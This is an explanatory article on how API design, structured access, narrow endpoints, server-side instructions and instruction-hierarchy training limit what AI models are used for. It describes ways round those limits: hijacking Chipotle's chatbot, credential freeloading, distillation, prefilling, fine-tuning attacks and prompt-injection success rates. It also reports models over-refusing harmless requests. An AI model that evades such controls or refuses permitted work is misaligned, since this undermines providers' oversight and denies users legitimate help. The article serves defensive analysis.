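# Can API design limit what an AI model is used for?

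## What it means to limit a model's uses through its interface

An application programming interface (API) is the set of requests that outside software can send to a program. Most companies that build highly capable AI models sell access to them through an API. The model stays on servers that the company owns or rents, and customers send it text or images and receive an answer. Because every request passes through those servers, the company can set use controls, which are limits on who may use the model, for what, and with which functions.

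Such limits matter because one model can do many things. A model that answers an airline's questions about hand luggage can usually write software too, and may be good at finding weaknesses in other people's software. Repurposing means using access that the provider gave for one purpose to do something else that the provider did not intend or allow. Whether interface design can reliably prevent this depends on which parts of the system the provider controls, and on what "reliably" means.

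### One request, from an app to the model and back

The service is built around the model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes these as numbers, learned from data in training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The weights are stored as a large file, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model. A model is open-weight when its developer lets everyone download the file.

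Suppose the airline has a help chat in its phone app, and a passenger asks whether a guitar counts as hand luggage. The app is the client, the software on the user's side. It sends the question to the airline's server, though in a very simple product the client would send it straight to the model provider. The server runs a scaffold (also called a harness), the program around the model that builds its prompts, runs its tools and controls what happens next. The scaffold might look up the baggage rules, put them before the passenger's question with an instruction to discuss only travel, and send all of this to the model provider.

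The bundle arrives at an endpoint, an address in the API with its own permitted inputs, outputs and functions. *Using the Messages API*, a developer guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, shows that a request needs only the name of a model, a maximum length for the reply and a list of messages. An optional system field holds instructions that apply from the start. The endpoint normally doesn't store the conversation, so the caller resends all of it with each request, and the earlier replies in it need not have come from Claude. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also lets customers store the conversation on its servers. OpenAI's *Create a model response* explains that the server then places the stored conversation before the new input. OpenAI also gives instructions in the developer or system role priority over the user's.

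Before the model processes a request, the provider's software checks the sender. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order. The server validates the request's credential, finds the account behind it, and looks up that account's permissions and remaining allowance. It then passes the request to the model and charges the usage to the account. Some providers run further checks. OpenAI's endpoint has a setting for cybersecurity work with three levels of access, and the server rejects a request that needs a level the customer's organisation lacks. Anthropic runs classifiers, separate AI systems that look for misuse. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it redirected requests to a weaker model, and told the user, if the classifiers linked them to cybersecurity, to biology and chemistry, or to distillation (training one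 model on the outputs of another).

The answer returns by the same route. In Anthropic's example, it includes the reason the model stopped and a count of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A short greeting used 12 input tokens and 6 output tokens. The airline's scaffold can check or trim the text before the phone shows it.

| Part | What it does | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
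| Client | Takes the question, shows the answer | The app operator writes it, but it runs on the user's device |
| Scaffold | Builds prompts, runs tools, chooses the next step | Usually the app operator, sometimes the provider |
| Endpoint | Fixes what a request may contain | Provider |
| Account check | Ties the request to a customer, permissions and an allowance | Provider |
| Classifiers | Look for misuse and block or divert requests | Provider |
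| Weights | Turn the input into an output | Provider |

The provider controls everything behind the endpoint, and outsiders mostly cannot see it. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as an interface in front of a hidden procedure, which may include pre-processing, one or more models and post-processing. The provider controls very little on the other side of the endpoint. It receives a credential and some text, and a stranger's script can send text that looks just like the airline's.

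A provider can extend this boundary by running the scaffold itself. Anthropic sells direct access to the model for customers who write their own scaffold, and also sells Claude Managed Agents, a ready-made scaffold that runs on managed infrastructure.

### Structured access

Some months before ChatGPT appeared, Toby Shevlane (2022) used the term "structured access", in a paper titled *Structured access*, for using this position for safety. The term means giving people controlled use of a model without giving them the model itself. A leading early example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI offered through an API under rules that barred uses such as targeted political advertising.

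Shevlane was responding to a debate about "publication norms", in which AI researchers discussed whether to release all of their work (the paper, the code and the weights) or only some of it. They treated a model as information, which anyone can copy once it is released, so the developer can no longer control its use. Shevlane proposed also treating a model as a tool that people can use without having a copy, much as they use a search engine without having its index.

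A cautious developer who can share a model only as information has to find a partial release that gives honest users enough and dishonest users too little. Shevlane argued that such a release may not exist, because both groups need much the same things from a model. If the missing piece is easy to rebuild, someone skilled will rebuild it and post the result where unskilled users can get it, but if it is hard to rebuild, most honest users will have to go without it too.

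Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a conversational model from 2019 that Microsoft trained on 147 million Reddit dialogues. Its replies could be offensive. Microsoft released the model without a decoder, the code that turns the model's numbers into sentences, and left that part to the user, according to its *DialoGPT* page. The page also lists several third-party decoders, one of them ten lines long. By January 2020 Microsoft was listing such decoders in the project's code repository, and by March it was directing people to versions on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that they could try with a few lines of code.

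One case does not prove the general claim, and a ten-line script is about the weakest barrier a developer could choose. Withholding the weights is a far stronger barrier, since rebuilding them means training a model. Structured access relies on that barrier, and Shevlane's framework has a separate class of controls to protect it. Use controls govern what people do with the existing system. Controls on modification and reproduction stop people from altering the system or making their own version, which would let them leave out the use controls. A provider may still allow some modification on its own terms. Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* mentions that OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3, which means training it further on their own data. The weights never left OpenAI's possession.

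The framework also separates software-level controls from procedural ones. A software-level control is part of the program and acts on each request. A procedural control works through people and paperwork, such as an application form, a contract or a review. The two distinctions are independent. Anthropic's distillation classifier is a software-level control on reproduction, while a contract that forbids customers to train rival models on the outputs is a procedural one.

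Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a current product that limits use through both software and procedure. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations can apply to use Mythos for beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research.

Shevlane preferred to build controls of this sort into a cloud service rather than into software that people run on their own machines. A user who has the software can remove the control, and the developer may never find out. A developer that runs the model on its own servers keeps the weights out of users' reach, monitors how people use the model, and cuts off those who break the rules. It could also notice when a customer's app grows beyond the scope the customer promised.

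The developer can also narrow the functions of a model on its servers, or withdraw it, if the model turns out to do serious harm. Nobody can do this to weights that people have already downloaded. Shevlane connects this with the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time a technology's effects are plain, nobody can reverse them. Anthropic used this kind of control over access when it suspended Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after launching them, and later restored both.

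These arguments show that a developer has more ways to control how a model is used in the cloud than how local software is used. In early 2022, there was little evidence of how well these controls work against people who try to get around them. Detecting when an app goes beyond its stated uses is the most doubtful of them, because it assumes that the provider can tell from the traffic what the app is for.

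Later writers have mostly built on the idea, though some object that it concentrates power in the developers. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, examined what access outside researchers need to study and evaluate a model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that people reach the most capable systems only through hosted interfaces or structured access agreements, with identity checks, logging and revocable access. Much proposed policy already depends on interface limits working.

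### What would count as reliable

An interface limit can be reliable without stopping everyone. It is reliable against a given user if getting past it takes more money or effort than the forbidden use is worth to that user, or takes so long that the provider notices in time to act. Anthropic applied the same standard to jailbreaks when it launched Claude Fable 5. The company said it was likely impossible to rule out every universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets around a model's safeguards across the board. It aimed to make the remaining ones "sufficiently slow and costly" that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale.

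The words "a given user" matter because a control may stop one user and not another. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways of governing AI models while they run, and insisted that a rating holds only against a named adversary. Fifteen of the twenty already had a commercial technical basis for use against a cooperative deployer (the business that puts the model into a product) and a user of low to medium capability. Ansari rated none of the twenty adequate against a highly capable, state-level deployer. These ratings are one researcher's judgements, not the results of attacks; a second rater re-scored seven of the mechanisms for readiness and agreed exactly on five. Still, the ratings differ enough between the two cases that saying a control "works" means little without naming the adversary.

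Most of the repurposing cases that matter involve three kinds of user. A casual user is curious or wants to save money, has no special skill, and gives up when the obvious method is blocked. A business stretching its terms has a real product and a real account. It knows what it promised the provider but gradually goes beyond that because a new feature would sell. It can afford engineers, but procedural controls can restrain it because it has a contract and a reputation to lose. A determined and well-funded adversary, such as a criminal group or a state agency, can pay for skilled staff and many accounts, does not care about the terms of service, and can keep trying for months. Ansari's more encouraging ratings apply to the casual user. They apply less well to the business because they assume that the deployer will cooperate.

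There are also four ways for a limit to fail. In the simplest, someone uses a permitted channel for another purpose, as when the passenger opens the airline's own chat window and asks for help with a programming problem. The account, client and endpoint are all permitted, and only the content of the request is out of place. This category includes jailbreaks and businesses whose approved app gradually becomes a different app.

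A limit can also fail when another program sends requests that look like those from the one program the provider or app operator meant to serve. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* describes a case where one kind of failure led to the other. In March 2026 people found that the customer-support chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle would answer coding questions in its own chat window. Developers then worked out how the chat function communicated with its server and connected a coding program to it directly. Chipotle quickly changed the product to close that route, and had not sued at the time of the article. A law professor interviewed by Gizmodo thought the company's costs had hardly changed. The people involved treated it largely as a joke, which suggests that it took little effort.

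Access may also pass to someone else when an account holder shares a login or resells capacity, or when a thief steals the credential. The provider then goes on serving someone it believes is its customer. Hou and colleagues found 513 open-source projects that take the free access AI companies offer through their own apps and turn it into independent APIs, often for use by other people's software. Of the 62 services whose terms they could examine, 58 explicitly forbade at least one of the practices involved. These figures don't measure how many people rely on the projects, but they make it doubtful that a prohibition in the terms deters much by itself. Many of the projects also imitate the official client, which can give them a second way around a limit.

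Finally, people can obtain the capability outside the interface. They can download an open-weight model of similar strength, steal the provider's weights, or train their own model on the restricted model's outputs, which is called distillation. Bengio and colleagues report that open-weight models have narrowed the gap with closed ones, and that developers cannot recall them after release. The provider's controls have no effect on a user who is content with such a model. Distillation begins with many requests through the interface, which the provider may detect and block, but once the copy exists, its owner can run it without sending the provider anything.

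## Endpoints that offer only some functions

The most direct way to limit what people do with a model is to leave the unwanted functions out of the endpoint. Suppose an airline's app lets passengers pick a type of luggage from a menu, and its server can answer only "cabin", "hold" or "not allowed". Nobody can get that server to return a computer program, whatever they send it.

A provider can restrict an endpoint's inputs, its outputs, the amount of either, and the settings a caller may change. Input restrictions often limit the format but not the subject. For example, OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference for one of its text endpoints, lists text as the only format for the developer's instructions, and WAV and MP3 as the only formats for recorded sound. A caller can still use a text field to ask about either software or guitars. A menu is much more restrictive, because the provider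 has written every possible input.

Limits on length and rate restrict how much a customer can use a model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 writes at most 128,000 tokens in one reply. In October 2026 Anthropic raised the maximum size of a request on its own API from 32 MB to 128 MB. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) describes three usage tiers with monthly limits, and customers move up automatically after buying enough credit. Because such limits loosen as customers spend more, they slow a student more than a well-funded group.

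### From a label to free text

The narrowest useful design is a classifier that returns a label or a score. In November 2026 OpenAI offered approved organisations an image classifier that helps human reviewers decide which images to look at first. Its only outputs are a signal for possible child sexual abuse material and another for possible AI-generated material of that kind.

A recognition service does somewhat more, returning a name from a list that the provider drew up. Google's service for finding celebrities in film works this way.

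Some endpoints return only typed answers, which have a form set in advance, such as yes or no, or a number. OpenAI's Decisions API, which left beta in October 2026, turns text and images into typed answers and takes up to 400 questions per request. The answers are short, but customers write the questions and can ask about any subject. OpenAI also sells the underlying model, GPT-6 Luna, through its ordinary text endpoints. It advertises the Decisions API as ten times faster than its main API and does not present it as a restriction.

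A transcription endpoint returns free text, though the text should only repeat what is in the recording. OpenAI's newer transcription models also accept free-form context and keyword hints, which help with unusual names. Callers can try to steer the model through any free-text field, so a transcription endpoint may be usable for more than transcription.

Endpoints for open text generation do not fix the subject or form of the output, and the broadest ones also give the model tools. OpenAI's Agents API, in public beta since September 2026, lets a model work in a sandbox (an isolated computer) and use a web browser, both on OpenAI's servers. Providers also reserve some entire models, such as those for cybersecurity, for approved customers.

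### How much an answer can carry

Information theory gives a ceiling on what an endpoint can pass to its caller. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities. If an endpoint returns one of *k* labels, and label *i* comes up with probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, the average information in an answer is

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log_2 p_i \leq \log_2 k$$

A classifier conveys the most information when every label is equally likely. With eight labels, that maximum is 3 bits per output, because 2³ = 8. Most classifiers convey less than their maximum. One that marks 99% of images "safe" and 1% "unsafe" conveys about 0.08 bits per image on average, because the caller could nearly always guess the label.

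The same formula covers text. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) puts GPT-4's vocabulary at about 100,000 tokens. Each token is a choice among 100,000 labels, so it carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits. A 1,000-token reply carries at most about 16,600 bits. Real replies carry far less, because nearly all token sequences are gibberish that a model would never write.

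| What one call returns | Most it can carry | Calls needed to match 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 bit | 16,600 |
| One of 8 labels | 3 bits | 5,500 |
| One name from a list of 8,000 | 13 bits | 1,300 |
| 400 yes-or-no answers | 400 bits | 42 |
| 1,000 tokens of text | 16,600 bits | 1 |
| 128,000 tokens of text | 2.1 million bits | less than 1 |

*N* calls can return at most *N* log₂ *k* bits in total. At 3 bits per call, it takes about 5,500 calls to reach the ceiling of a single 1,000-token reply. That takes about 55 days at 100 requests a day, but less than an hour at 100 a minute. The rate limit therefore matters as much as the number of labels, and *N* has to include calls from every account that the same person controls. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* mentions distillation efforts that use thousands of fake accounts.

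The number of bits an endpoint can return doesn't measure how much harm it can do. The police of a repressive state can learn from a one-bit answer whether a certain dissident was at a protest, and a spammer can use a spam filter's one-bit answers to find out which messages will get through. A bedtime story may contain thousands of bits and hurt nobody. A long transcript can also contain many bits, but most of its information was already in the caller's own recording.

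The bound is most useful for harms that need a long answer, such as working software or detailed instructions. An endpoint with eight labels cannot return such an answer in one call, and a strict limit on calls makes getting it over many calls very slow. The bound offers almost no reassurance about harms that depend on a single fact.

The same reasoning applies to tools. An AI agent that can open any web address could put private data into the address, where the website's owner would see it. In October 2026 Anthropic, citing the risk of data leaks, restricted its managed agents' web tool to addresses that had already appeared in the session, for example in a user's message or a search result. An agent limited to eight known addresses can reveal at most 3 bits per visit through its choice.

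### Google's list of celebrities

Google has run a narrow endpoint for face recognition, a sensitive function, since 2019. Biometric Update reported in *Google Cloud pauses facial recognition offering to work out responsible use challenges* that the company had decided not to sell general-purpose face recognition through an API until it worked out how to avoid abuse. A general service would let a customer upload photographs of anyone and search for them in any footage.

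In October 2019 Google released a much smaller version for film, television and sports companies. Barnes and Schwartz (2019), in *Celebrity Recognition now available to approved media & entertainment customers*, explained that it recognises only people on a list that Google built from licensed images. The list had thousands of names, mainly actors and athletes who make their living by choosing to appear on screen. Google does not let customers add anyone, even for private use, so that nobody can turn the service into a more general one. Celebrities can ask Google to remove them.

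When Google Cloud's celebrity recognition feature matches a face, it returns the person's name, an identifier and a box showing where the face is. Google reviews each customer by hand. An applicant must be an established media company or a partner, with an approved use, and may search only professionally produced material. Google Cloud's *Celebrity recognition* still directs customers to an application form.

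Google designed these limits with BSR, a non-profit that advises companies on human rights. Google paid for BSR's assessment, but BSR kept editorial control. In *Google Celebrity Recognition API Human Rights Assessment* (2019), BSR warned that "celebrity" had no agreed definition, that a list of celebrities might include children, and that famous people attract harassment on a scale few private individuals face. It recommended a narrow definition, an opt-out and a check on customers, and Google adopted all three.

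The list is much more secure than the rule about footage. Google's server enforces the list, and it has nothing to match an unlisted private person's face against, so no request will return that person's name. The rule about footage depends on customers following it. According to Google Cloud's documentation, a request contains an image and the name of the celebrity list, but no evidence of where the image came from. An approved customer could presumably send pictures from a security camera and learn when a listed actor walked past. BSR acknowledged that Google had limited insight into what customers did with the service, and recommended talking with customers regularly about real uses and possible misuse.

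The number of bits in an output is also a poor measure here of the harm it could do. In an image 1,000 pixels square, the four coordinates of the box can carry about 40 bits, three times as many as a name from a list of 8,000, but the name is the part that could harm someone.

BSR also pointed out that other companies sold celebrity recognition, and that a customer Google turned away might buy from one with fewer controls.

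### What a missing function gains and costs

A jailbreak gets a model to do something it can do but has been trained to refuse. If the endpoint doesn't offer that function, there is no refusal to overcome. An attacker may trick a classifier into returning the wrong label, but will still receive only a label.

The limit also does not depend on recognising the caller. People could use Chipotle's support chatbot as a coding assistant because it accepted and returned free text. If it had chosen from fifty prewritten replies, even a program that perfectly imitated the official app could have received only those replies. The limit holds against casual users, businesses that stretch their terms of use and determined adversaries, unless they can break into the server or use a less restricted endpoint.

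Small menus are also easy to test. If the airline offers 40 kinds of luggage and 10 kinds of ticket, there are 400 possible requests, and its staff can read every answer before launch. But the airline could then store those answers in a table and would hardly need a language model to answer passengers. Passengers whose requests aren't on the menu, such as someone who has bought a spare seat for a cello, will have to telephone.

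The main drawback of offering only some functions is that the provider has to foresee each use, and it will miss some harmless ones. Under Google's definition, a broadcaster that wants to find politicians in its news archive probably gets no help. Customers pay for a general model largely because they don't know in advance everything they will want from it, so a provider that sells only narrow functions gives up much of that business.

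OpenAI tried a compromise in the early days of GPT-3. *Structured access* describes how the company sorted uses into those that were generally safe, those it prohibited and those it would judge case by case. A chatbot that answered only mathematics questions was likely to be acceptable, while an open-ended one was not. But the endpoint produced free text in both cases, so the app's developer had to restrict what the app could do, and OpenAI had to check that they had.

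A narrow endpoint doesn't restrict users who can also access the general one. A customer who finds the Decisions API too restrictive can send the same question to the same model through the Responses API and get an essay. A narrow endpoint can serve as a safeguard only if the provider denies the same user access to the general one, which few providers of general models do for ordinary customers.

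### Settings that widen an endpoint

Returning probabilities with an answer may look like a technical detail, but it can undo much of a limit. At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones, called logprobs. If an endpoint returns one of eight labels and a 32-bit confidence score for each of the eight, the scores can carry up to 256 bits of information, compared with 3 for the label. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues showed that logprobs could reveal part of a hidden model, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make that harder.

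Honest customers also have good uses for log probabilities. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) introduced them for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service, and recommended them for finding faults and building more reliable apps. This was more than a year after the 2024 research, so Google evidently thought it could offer them safely in some form.

Google has since stopped returning log probabilities for newer models. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a customer reported that the feature had worked until that day, when it began returning an error. In another thread there, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug or a decision, and whether the feature would return. The reply, which gave no reason, was that it was working as intended and that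 the 3.x models no longer return log probabilities.

OpenAI's practice has varied from model to model. Users in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, quoted an error message stating that reasoning models do not support log probabilities, yet they could still get them from GPT-5.1. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its changelog listed log probabilities as unsupported, along with custom values for temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of words is. Again there was no explanation. Fear of copying, cost and simplicity are all plausible motives for both companies, and outsiders cannot tell which mattered.

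Anthropic has withdrawn prefilling, a function that let callers write the first words of Claude's answer, which the model then continued. In 2025 Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended prefilling for skipping introductions, keeping a character consistent in role-play, and getting answers in formats that other software can read. Prefilling also let the caller write the part of the answer where a refusal would normally come.

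Claude models from version 4.6 onward do not support prefilling. The change broke some customers' software. Agno, which makes tools for building agents, describes silent failures and malformed requests in *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026). It fixed them by automatically adding an extra user message.

Several of the newest Claude models also reject requests that force the model to use a tool, and Claude Haiku 5.5 can reject custom sampling settings such as temperature. Anthropic does not explain these changes in its release notes. Elsewhere in the notes, it says that text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 might lack its hidden watermark if the customer has changed the sampling settings. A setting that looks harmless can evidently interfere with a safeguard, although Anthropic does not give this as its reason for removing any settings.

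Anthropic does explain why its newest models refuse a request if the caller has altered the earlier conversation around the model's hidden reasoning. It says such edits are a common technique in distillation, though they also have legitimate uses, such as summarising a long conversation to save space. It has added other ways to do some of these things. Anthropic first applied the rule to accounts opened on or after August 31, 2026, where it saw the most abuse, and then to every account that uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. Customers whose software rewrites old messages have to change the software or let the model answer without its earlier reasoning.

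### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can undo a limit more thoroughly than any of these settings, because it changes the model itself. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) describes how the service works. The customer uploads a dataset of inputs paired with the outputs they want, and chooses a few training settings, such as the number of passes through the data. The provider trains its base model on these pairs and lets the customer use the resulting model.

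Customers have good reasons to want fine-tuning. It can teach a model a company's preferred format or a specialist task, or give a cheap model some of the skill of an expensive one. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on experts' demonstrations led to what was then the best score on SWE-bench, a test of software repair.

The provider trained the original model to refuse certain requests. Further training can weaken those refusals along with its other learned behaviour, so the provider no longer offers quite the model it tested. Shevlane had suggested that developers vet each proposed modification. In practice, providers run classifiers over the dataset and reject it if the classifiers flag too much of it as harmful. *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (2025), a UK AI Security Institute study by Davies, Winsor and colleagues, found that the defences then in use were ineffective. In the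 full paper, *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* (2025), they added that their method was not the most practical form of attack and that they did not expect it to raise the risk in the short term.

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service in stages. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On July 2, it shut out those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From January 6, 2027, the remaining customers will be unable to start new training. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. For fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, that will be on January 14, 2027.

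OpenAI's published timetable gives no reason for the change, safety or otherwise. One customer in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on the company's forum, guessed that OpenAI wanted to save money and complained that the change hurt the main appeal of its services. For new models, closing the endpoint removes this way around the limits, but it also removes the legitimate uses of fine-tuning. When OpenAI announced the change, businesses could still fine-tune Gemini through Google's Vertex AI and Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, according to the software vendor Tessl (2026).

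## Instructions and context held on the provider's server

An app operator that needs free-text input and output can still control part of what the model reads. The airline's server can put instructions before every question, where passengers cannot edit them. Server-side context means instructions, documents or conversation history that the provider or app operator adds where the caller cannot change them. It is easy to add, and the endpoint remains as general as before.

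### How the server builds a request

The passenger's phone only needs to send the question and a code that identifies the conversation. The airline's server adds the rest, in an order its programmers chose, and the provider may put its own instructions above the airline's.

| Part of the request | Who writes it | What the passenger can change |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's instructions | Provider | Nothing |
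| Airline's instructions | Airline | Nothing |
| Baggage rules | Airline | Only which rules the server fetches, through the wording of the question |
| Earlier conversation | Passenger and model | Nothing, once the server has stored it |
| New question | Passenger | Everything |

*Structured access* contains an early example, a template for an app that uses GPT-3 to answer only mathematics questions. GPT-3 continues whatever text it receives, so the app's code writes the beginning of a question-and-answer sheet. The first two questions are about the names for the long side of a triangle and for a whole number, and both have correct answers. The third question is who the Democratic candidate was in the 1996 US presidential election, and its answer is an apology that the app only deals with mathematics. The code then adds the user's question and the word "Answer", and shows the user what GPT-3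 writes next.

The server fixes the three examples, their order and the place where the user's text goes. The user supplies one piece of text, which can be about anything. Shevlane hoped that the model would generalise from one refusal, about politics, to all other non-mathematical subjects. But the template doesn't define mathematics, so it doesn't settle whether GPT-3 should answer someone who asks what share of the vote a candidate needed to win.

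The template also restricts only the app's users. The app's developer can rewrite it at any time, so the provider still has to monitor incoming prompts for signs that the app has gone beyond its promised scope.

### Why an instruction is not a lock

The table lists the parts of a request separately, but the model receives them as one sequence of tokens, with special markers showing where each message begins and who sent it. The model predicts the next token from everything before it, including the markers. Putting baggage rules in the context doesn't remove the model's ability to write software.

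David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with the older problem of SQL injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into an ordinary web form, and the database carries them out. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's text so that the database never treats the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent, because they process instructions and data in the same way. David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection, in which text from a user or a document overrides the operator's instructions.

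The telephone network once had a similar weakness, according to Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024). Control signals travelled on the same line as the voice, so a caller could whistle commands to the network. A standard adopted in the 1980s stopped this by moving the signals to a separate channel.

Unlike an instruction, an access check in ordinary code does not depend on the prompt, so clever wording cannot get around it. OpenAI's check on levels of cybersecurity access, for example, only compares two values before the model runs. A bug or a stolen credential can still defeat the check.

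The airline can use such checks for some of its rules. If its server confirms who is logged in before fetching a booking, the model never receives other passengers' bookings and cannot reveal them. That is far safer than giving the model every booking and instructing it not to reveal other passengers' bookings. But ordinary code cannot look up whether a question is about travel. That requires interpreting the question, which operators usually leave to the model.

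### Training models to rank instructions

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) proposed training models to prioritize instructions from some sources over others. They compared existing models to a computer that runs every program with full privileges. They wanted the app developer's system message to outrank the user's messages, and the user's messages to outrank text from tools such as web search.

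A model trained this way should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it fits the higher-ranked ones. For example, a chatbot that sells cars should speak Spanish on request, but should not become a gardening assistant. According to Wallace and colleagues, it should also refuse to explain the Navier–Stokes equation, even though that request contradicts nothing in its instructions.

For compatible instructions, the researchers split requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces and placed the pieces at different ranks. They trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For most conflicts, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. This training raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's robustness by up to 63% on their main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training. Describing the ranking in the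 system message, without the training, worked much less well. The trained model refused more harmless requests that looked like attacks, and the researchers expected that powerful attacks would still succeed.

OpenAI has since divided the top rank in two, with its own system messages above its customers' developer messages. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking with sets. Let *B*<sub>*i*−1</sub> be the replies that all the higher-ranked messages allow, and *C<sub>i</sub>* the replies that satisfy the next message down. The replies still allowed after that message are

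$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if } B_{i-1} \cap C_i \neq \emptyset \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In an example of the rule from OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), a developer tells the model to act as a mathematics tutor and not to give answers away. A student then asks for only the answer to *x*² + 2*x* + 1 = 0. No reply can satisfy both the developer and the student, so the model should ignore the student's demand and begin by factoring the equation. If the student asks for a hint in Spanish, the model should give one without revealing the answer, which satisfies both.

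Under the rule, the developer's wording matters. If the developer writes only "You are a maths tutor" and the student asks for a poem, the student gets one, because a tutor can arguably write a poem and so the two sets overlap. To prevent this, the developer has to say that the tutor does nothing else.

No part of the model calculates these sets. Training makes replies that obey the rule more likely, but a model can still give the user's request too much weight, as *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) points out.

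Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini against another model that kept generating new attacks, while a short program checked whether each reply followed the higher-ranked instruction. Average robustness on 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Robustness rose from 83% to 95% in conflicts between developer and user, and from 97% to 99% on a test where users tried to get answers out of a tutor. The model became slightly worse at ordinary chat, where its win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%.

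When the system and developer messages conflicted, however, the score stayed at 86%. This is the relevant figure for a provider that wants to use instructions to restrain its customers rather than to help them restrain their users.

### How often models stay on topic

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) directly measured how well models keep to an operator's scope. The researchers wrote system prompts for 21 single-purpose assistants, including one for bank customers and one for scheduling medical appointments. Each prompt listed what the assistant should and should not answer, with examples and a standard refusal. The researchers then asked 3,351 exam questions on other subjects, first plainly and then disguised to resemble the assistant's normal work. They also asked questions within each assistant's scope, to check for excessive refusals.

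| Model | Answered proper questions | Refused plain off-topic questions | Refused disguised ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

These models are now old, but their results still show that the same system prompt can limit one model fairly well and another hardly at all. An operator that switches to a cheaper model may not notice the difference. GPT-4o mini looks safe, but it also refused a third of the proper questions.

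Lei and colleagues also tried adding a reminder after the user's text, telling the model to concentrate on its system prompt. Llama's refusal rate for disguised questions rose from 4% to 85%, and GPT-5's from 63% to 73%. But the reminder also made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a cheaper Google model, refuse 43% of proper questions, up from 3%.

More recent models do better on average. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations, five times each, on conflicts between a system message and a single user message. The models followed the system message in 84.6% of cases on average. They did best at keeping to permitted topics and opinions, with 93.8%. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 98% on this, while Qwen 3 235B, an open-weight model, scored 73%. When the system message forbade the models to use any tools, they obeyed in only 53.2% of cases. An operator can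 prevent the use of a tool more reliably by not connecting it.

Wording also affected compliance here. When McCauley and colleagues strengthened the system message in 99 matched scenarios, partly by telling the model to ignore attempts to override it, average compliance rose from 78.3% to 93.2%.

The best published result against deliberate attacks comes from OpenAI, which found that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% (one in 2,000) of direct attacks by OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). If each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − 0.9995<sup>*n*</sup>, which reaches one half at about 1,400 attempts, or two weeks at 100 questions a day. This is only a rough guide, because real attempts are not independent. A skilled attacker learns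 from failures, while an unskilled one repeats them. Repeating a request does not help an attacker get past an access check that has no bugs.

Documents that the server fetches pose a further risk if outsiders wrote them. Malicious instructions in emails, web pages and other material that Sol received through tools succeeded 3.77% of the time, about 75 times as often as the direct attacks.

Real questions are also more complicated than exam questions. In *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined 1,000 cases from deployed chatbots and found that 47.6% involved more than one company policy. For example, a company might allow its chatbot to describe products but forbid it to give medical advice. If a customer asks what a food product contains and whether it is suitable for their diabetes, the chatbot should answer the first part and decline the second.

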